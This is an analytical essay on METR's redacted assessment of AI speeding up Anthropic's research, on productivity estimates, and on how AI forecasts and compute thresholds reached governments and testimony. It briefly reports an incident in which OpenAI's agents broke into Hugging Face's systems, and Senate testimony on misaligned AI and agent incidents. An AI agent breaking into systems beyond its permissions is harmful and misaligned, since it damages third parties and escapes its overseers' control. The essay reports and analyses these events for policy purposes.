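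METR also considered evidence that it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, meaning tasks whose results a program or language model can grade. METR wrote that it would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. In late 2025 other factors had probably played a large part, and one researcher said hiring was probably the most important. By October 2026 METR thought AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but with AI they tried far more of them. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

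### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it was protecting "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. METR listed what it had seen but could not discuss. Some of it was hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted kept private.

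METR wrote that readers therefore have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

The redactions matter more because the evidence was ambiguous. METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Another team might reach a different answer from the same evidence, but outsiders cannot reassess it without the private files. Readers would have lost little if those files had contained one decisive number, because a trustworthy evaluator could have confirmed it.

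The redactions also affect the most worrying finding. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no bottleneck that would obviously stop further acceleration over the next year. Anyone forecasting 2027 needs to know whether that is true, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He would have preferred fewer redactions, but would rather have this report than none, and suggested that Congress ask for the full version.

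An evaluator who sees more confidential information will usually have to leave more out of the published report, and this has been true of METR's reviews of Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have blocked the review altogether, but it removed nothing. For the November assessment, METR had much better access and controlled its own conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the best evidence.

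### Working from the numbers that are public

Outsiders can analyze the figures Anthropic does release. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its engineers were contributing eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR assumed that each line was as useful as before and applied several standard economic models, all of which implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output (Kwa, 2026). Some of his colleagues disagreed and could say which assumption they rejected.

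Anthropic's figure of a fourfold gain in productivity, which came from its staff, met a similar response. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks whether Anthropic would really value having its AI only as much as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour without it. Redwood thought this very unlikely. Estimates of productivity gains depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a survey of AI users by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

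Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted assessment, used the public estimate to work out how much AI must be helping each researcher. Progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more training compute. If algorithms supplied a share s of the old growth, and total progress is now G times as fast with no change in the growth of compute, progress in algorithms must have sped up by a factor of

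1 + (G − 1) ÷ s

With G at 2, this gives 3 if s is a half and 2.5 if s is two thirds, which matches Cotra's range. She widened it to between 2 and 3 because G and AI's share of the speed-up are uncertain. In her simplest model, researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. She then raised her estimate to about 10, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

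Anthropic's staff had said that their best internal model made them about 12 times as fast, and Cotra found that this matched her own figure surprisingly well. METR treated the staff figure as very loose evidence because it came from informal polls in which people voted with emoji. Cotra's figure is also sensitive to G. With s at a half and no allowance for ideas getting harder to find, METR's lowest ratio, 1.1, implies that AI makes researchers 1.4 times as productive, while a ratio of 1.4 implies 3.2 times and the highest ratio, 2.9, implies 23 times. The public evidence therefore can't settle whether AI helps researchers modestly or transforms their work.

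Google DeepMind also has an internal capability index, with different results. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company reported in October that its index had risen at a steady rate, with no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code. One model scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior DeepMind executive, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported. Progress may have changed in the meantime, or he may have meant something the index doesn't measure. Outsiders can't recompute the index to find out, and they can't compare DeepMind's models with Anthropic's unreleased ones on a single scale to see whether the two companies really differ.

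### Transparent evidence or trusted evaluators

Six weeks before METR's assessment came out, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* against relying on evaluators' conclusions. She wrote that most companies' statements about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify, so outside investigators should produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Readers would then have to trust the investigators' honesty, but not their judgement on hard scientific questions.

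She expected three benefits. Competing companies would learn about each other's safety methods in enough detail to copy them, which is hard to arrange privately. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from moving fast, could help set safety standards. The public could tell good evaluators from bad ones, which would make it harder for a company to choose a friendly evaluator.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that the company wants to be publicly accountable, but that some of the relevant information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. Anthropic therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them share "evidence and reasoned conclusions". By then it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's, and was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. It required evaluators to hold no shares in the company they evaluate.

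The two positions overlap. Cotra accepts some redactions, and her own investigation of a security incident at Hugging Face published its methods but not its prompts or code. Anthropic wants evaluators to publish evidence. They disagree most about competitors, because Cotra wants rival companies to read the details and Anthropic redacts details so that they can't. Both can be right, depending on the subject, since learning how to monitor AI agents makes a rival safer but learning which training methods worked best helps it move faster. Most evidence about acceleration would help rivals move faster, so METR's November assessment is an unusually hard case for Cotra's proposal.

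She noted that Anthropic had redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. She still called METR's assessment the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years and concluded that Anthropic had crossed its threshold. She knows the people who did the work, but most readers don't and would have to take much more on trust to reach the same conclusion.

### Errors that access finds and errors that publication finds

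METR's access exposed problems that readers of the public reports could not have found. METR saw the survey questions and corresponded with Anthropic, which is how it learned that one employee had never answered. It also had both versions of the August report, so it could see that the public sentence was more reassuring than the private one. An analysis of released products would also have missed the newest internal models, which helped raise the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Anthropic was unlikely ever to publish this material, so without METR's access, probably nobody outside the company would have seen it.

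Publication is better at finding mistakes in the analysis, including the evaluator's own. METR has skilled statisticians, yet its public time-horizon program contained a faulty penalty for at least ten weeks. A similar mistake in its private work on Anthropic's data could last much longer, because only METR, which did the work, and Anthropic, which has a stake in the result, can check it. The assessment took about 27 person-weeks, whereas thousands of people can examine a public file, including hostile readers and people who think of unusual tests. For example, titotal found the faulty speed-up formula in the AI 2027 model by running it backwards, which its authors had not thought to do.

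Access also depends on the company's cooperation. Midway through the work, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had been discussing a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Critics who use public files don't risk losing access to what they have already downloaded.

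Companies could publish more without giving away their methods. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic had a Claude model review the August report and published its criticisms. One was that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that was among the most informative about alignment, when it could have described it in general terms. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. Anthropic could also give a second evaluator the private evidence behind METR's 80 percent figure without disclosing the figure itself. If the second evaluator arrived at 50 percent, that would show the public how much the figure depends on who is judging, while revealing almost nothing to competitors.

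## How the forecasts reached governments

METR's time horizons are public, unlike the evidence Anthropic redacted. They have probably appeared in more government-backed documents than any other measurement used by AI forecasters. The most prominent of these documents is the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its advisory panel has members from about 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) helps run its secretariat. The report doesn't represent the views of those governments.

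### Time horizons in the International AI Safety Report

METR published its time-horizon measure in March 2025, two months too late for the report's first edition. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) included it that October in an interim update, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, writing that the best AI's 50 percent time horizon had grown from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year. They explained the measure and warned that AI does worse on realistic work than on benchmarks. They gave no uncertainty interval for either time horizon, although METR publishes wide ones.

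In the second full edition, published in February 2026, Bengio's team included a chart of METR's 80 percent horizons. The team wrote that the best systems had a horizon of about 30 minutes, which was doubling every seven months. If that continued, AI could do software tasks lasting several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. The team added that an 80 percent success rate is too low for many jobs and that METR's tasks leave out difficulties such as incomplete information. It again gave no interval for the horizon or the doubling time.

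A reader of both documents could have noticed a discrepancy. Growing from 18 minutes to two hours takes 2.7 doublings, so the October figures imply a doubling every four to five months, while the seven-month figure is the long-run average. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, METR's evidence for a faster recent rate at first rested on only six data points. METR's early 2026 update came too late for an edition that covered evidence published before December 2025.

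The choice of doubling time greatly affects the forecast for 2030. Starting from 30-minute tasks in December 2025, a seven-month doubling time gives tasks of about 64 hours, or eight working days, by January 2030. A doubling time of 4.2 months gives about 1,600 hours, or ten months of full-time work. By comparison, the mistake METR corrected in March 2026 changed recent models' 50 percent horizons by at most 20 percent. An official updating the 2026 edition should therefore change the doubling time first.

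Bengio's team conveyed uncertainty better when it used panel forecasts. The edition gives the Forecasting Research Institute's estimates of the chance that AI will soon make six years' worth of progress in two years. The median was 20 percent among experts in AI forecasting and 8 percent among superforecasters. The edition also gives four OECD scenarios for 2030, from stalled progress to AI that matches people at most cognitive work. One panel forecast quickly went out of date. Experts expected AI to score 75 percent on part of the FrontierMath benchmark by 2030, but the best score on FrontierMath was 94 percent by September 2026.

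The edition also states that algorithms become two to six times as efficient each year, and that at the upper end of this range AI would need 10 to 100 times less computing power by 2030 for the same ability. But sixfold annual gains over four years would cut the computing power needed by a factor of about 1,300. A factor of 10 to 100 fits annual gains of two- to threefold.

### AISI's own trend

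AISI built its own version of the measure for cyberattacks. Its public *Frontier AI Trends Report* said that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explained that AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months for cyber tasks in November 2025 and revised it to 4.7 months in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

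AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do 16-minute cyber tasks 80 percent of the time. The revision matters for planning because two years of growth would raise that task length to about two hours at the old rate and nine hours at the new one.

AISI reported the uncertainty more fully than Bengio's team did. It showed error bands from 1,000 resamples of its results and reported that leaving out any one model gave a doubling time of between 4.1 and 5 months. It also disclosed that only six tasks last eight hours or more, that experts estimated the lengths of most tasks instead of timing them, and that it had capped the computation each AI could use. Mythos Preview completed all six long tasks every time despite the cap, so the tasks can no longer show where such a model starts to fail. AISI wrote that its fitted curve is "not a future prediction".

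As a cross-check, AISI calculated from METR's results that the 80 percent horizon was doubling every 4.2 months, or every 4 months with Mythos Preview included. METR added that model to its chart in May 2026, so AISI was using figures from after the March correction. This is the clearest case of a government body reworking METR's numbers instead of repeating its headline figure. AISI needed only the published horizons and release dates for the calculation, not METR's code.

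### Readers in Washington

The best-documented reader of *AI 2027* in the US administration is Vice President JD Vance. In May 2025 he told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that he had read the paper by Kokotajlo, one of Douthat's earlier guests. Vance then discussed whether America could risk pausing AI development if China did not. The race between the two countries is central to the scenario's plot, so he seems to have absorbed the story more than the simulation. He read it before titotal published the critique, and nothing public shows whether he heard about the later corrections.

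*AI 2027* was written in the hope of reaching readers like this. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said that a scenario feels more real to a wide audience than an abstract argument does.

Documented uses of Aschenbrenner's essay inside government are rarer than its reputation suggests. Ivanka Trump recommended it on social media in September 2024, when she held no office. She wrote that it predicted the world was on course for AGI by 2027, though Aschenbrenner had only called AGI by then "strikingly plausible". That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AGI. Aschenbrenner had predicted a government project of that kind, but the recommendation mentions neither him nor a timeline, and it is unclear whether the commissioners took the idea from his essay, directly or indirectly.

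### Numbers in testimony

On 30 September 2026, Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that companies could automate the whole process of AI research "any year now" and that he personally put the chance at "about 50%" by the end of 2028. This matched the SAR forecast he had published in August. In his five-minute talk, published as Kokotajlo (2026) in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he did not mention the AI Futures Model or give a range of dates, though he also submitted longer written testimony.

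The senators therefore didn't hear how much Kokotajlo's own team disagreed. Lifland's August median for AC was about a year later than the date Kokotajlo gave for automating everything, even though AC is an easier milestone.

Kokotajlo also recommended that OpenAI and Anthropic cut the share of computing power they use for AI research from around half to, for example, 10 percent. He said this would slow them significantly but gave no estimate. By Greenblatt's formula, a fivefold cut in experimental computing power would roughly halve the speed of software progress if researchers' labour stayed the same. To check whether the companies had slowed, Kokotajlo suggested seeing if their progress towards automating research fell below its trend. The government would need much the same data for this that Anthropic later redacted from METR's assessment.

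The hearing was mostly about an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reported that the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, asked why developers shouldn't simply pay for the damage their systems cause. He was preparing a liability bill, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Supporting such a bill doesn't require a view on when AI will automate research.

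Other witnesses also focused on what people had observed. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), METR's president stressed that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done. Marius Hobbhahn, one of the people who had rerun Cotra's model, testified as head of Apollo Research. His *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that Claude leads 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. That figure may be more useful to a forecaster than a published guess, but senators cannot recalculate it.

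In a rare case, a witness at a House hearing in June cited a published forecast and checked it against the outcome. Speaking for the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, Meserole (2026) argued in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* that recent models fitted long-term trends. He cited a paper from early 2025 that had predicted a rise from about 60 to 87 percent on a software engineering benchmark within a year, and judged the forecast largely correct. He did not cite the paper's other headline forecast, which was 54 percent for agents with little specialised tuning.

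Some forecasters have had more private access. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* reported that Cotra, Hinton and the physicist Max Tegmark would brief senators for an hour on 16 September. If Cotra gave a timeline forecast there, outsiders can't compare it with her published ones.

Legislators have received risk estimates with even less detail. Former industry insiders testified at a New York City Council hearing in October that humanity was "more likely than not" to lose control of AI (Gioino, 2026, *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not tell the council how big the risk was. The ratings in Anthropic's August report addressed a much narrower question than the council's.

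Clear examples of legislators quoting survey medians are hard to find. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* collects remarks from a House hearing on China, including one congresswoman's description of superintelligence as among the largest existential threats. The members describe how serious the danger is but don't attach a probability to it. The panel medians in the International AI Safety Report are better evidence that survey-style forecasts reach officials.

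### The compute thresholds

The US federal government and California both set rules for AI models based on the amount of computation used to train them. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The order included no reasons for either threshold. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but California adopted the 10²⁶ threshold in its AI safety law that September.

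The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents. The Act's preamble explains that training computation roughly indicates what a model can do, and that the threshold should change as algorithms and hardware improve. The European Commission said 10²⁵ would capture the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini.

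Neither text cites a forecasting model, and the thresholds don't resemble the output of one. Cotra's lowest anchor for transformative AI has a median of 10²⁸ operations, which is 100 times the American threshold and 1,000 times the European one. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Both governments seem to have chosen a power of ten near the largest models of 2023, with the EU's just below GPT-4 and the US's just above it. Officials may have consulted forecasts privately while drafting, but no published reasoning depends on them.

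Critics could still test the assumption that computation indicates capability. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, disclosed that its V3 model of December 2024 used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula, six times parameters times tokens, gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. V3 was clearly better than the original GPT-4, though it used about a sixth of the computation and falls well below the European threshold.

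Published estimates of algorithmic progress predict such cases. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train in late 2023 would take about 4 × 10²³ in late 2026. The International AI Safety Report's annual range of two- to sixfold gives between 5 × 10²² and 1.3 × 10²⁴. Meanwhile, companies are spending more on training, so more models exceed 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI had counted over 30 by mid-2025.

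The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the relationship between computation and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for fixed thresholds to work. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds as a first filter for deciding which models regulators should examine. I find their defence convincing for large models, since regulators can apply a threshold before training ends, but V3 shows that the filter can miss a capable model. Neither government stated what probability of harm its threshold was meant to correspond to, so nobody can say how far off either one is.

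A legal threshold has to be a single number with no error bar, so the EU allowed for uncertainty through procedure. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold is safe enough to be exempt from the extra duties, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold for those duties or change the threshold.

### What happened when the sources changed

| Official text | What it took from a forecast or measurement | Code or data cited | Uncertainty carried | Later revision |
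|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, October 2025 update | Two time horizons | Research cited, not code | Caveats, no interval | None apparent |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 edition | Chart and doubling time | METR's paper, not code | Caveats, no interval | None apparent |
| AISI's post on cyber trends | Doubling time, recalculated | METR's results | Error bands for AISI's own trend | Used figures from after the correction |
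| Kokotajlo's Senate talk | One probability and date | No | No range | None apparent |
| Meserole's House testimony | One benchmark forecast | Paper cited | No | None apparent |
| US executive order | No forecast cited | No | No | Revoked |
| EU AI Act | No forecast cited | No | Through exceptions | Commission can amend |

No document that cited time horizons before March 2026 appears to have changed because of METR's correction. The Australian Department of Industry's web page for the *International AI safety report 2026* is marked as updated on 1 June 2026, but so is its page for the October 2025 update, which suggests routine website maintenance.

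Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they had added interim updates because a yearly report could not keep up with AI's progress. The updates get new evidence to officials sooner, but the 2026 edition still gives the seven-month doubling time with no warning attached.

Kokotajlo's figure went out of date faster. Six weeks after he testified, he and his colleagues moved their forecast for SAR up to 2027, but the Senate record still lists the end of 2028. The newer forecast is easy to find for people who follow the AI Futures Project, but a senator who remembers only the earlier date has no reason to look for an update.

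It is unclear how much publication helped any of these forecasts reach officials. AISI could not have recalculated METR's doubling time without METR's published results, so publication clearly affected that use. There is no direct evidence that releasing the code for *AI 2027* made a difference, though it may have. Vance apparently didn't need the code, but the supplements may have persuaded journalists to take the scenario seriously, and he came across Kokotajlo through a journalist. The Senate talk and the essay show only that a forecast can reach powerful people without a model attached. Measuring the effect of publication would require officials' own accounts of why they trusted one forecast over another, or a comparison of similar forecasts released with and without their models.

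METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists the open-source release of Hawk, its software for running large numbers of AI evaluations, "for use by others including at least one government unit". A government can use Hawk to measure AI systems itself and can keep the results private.
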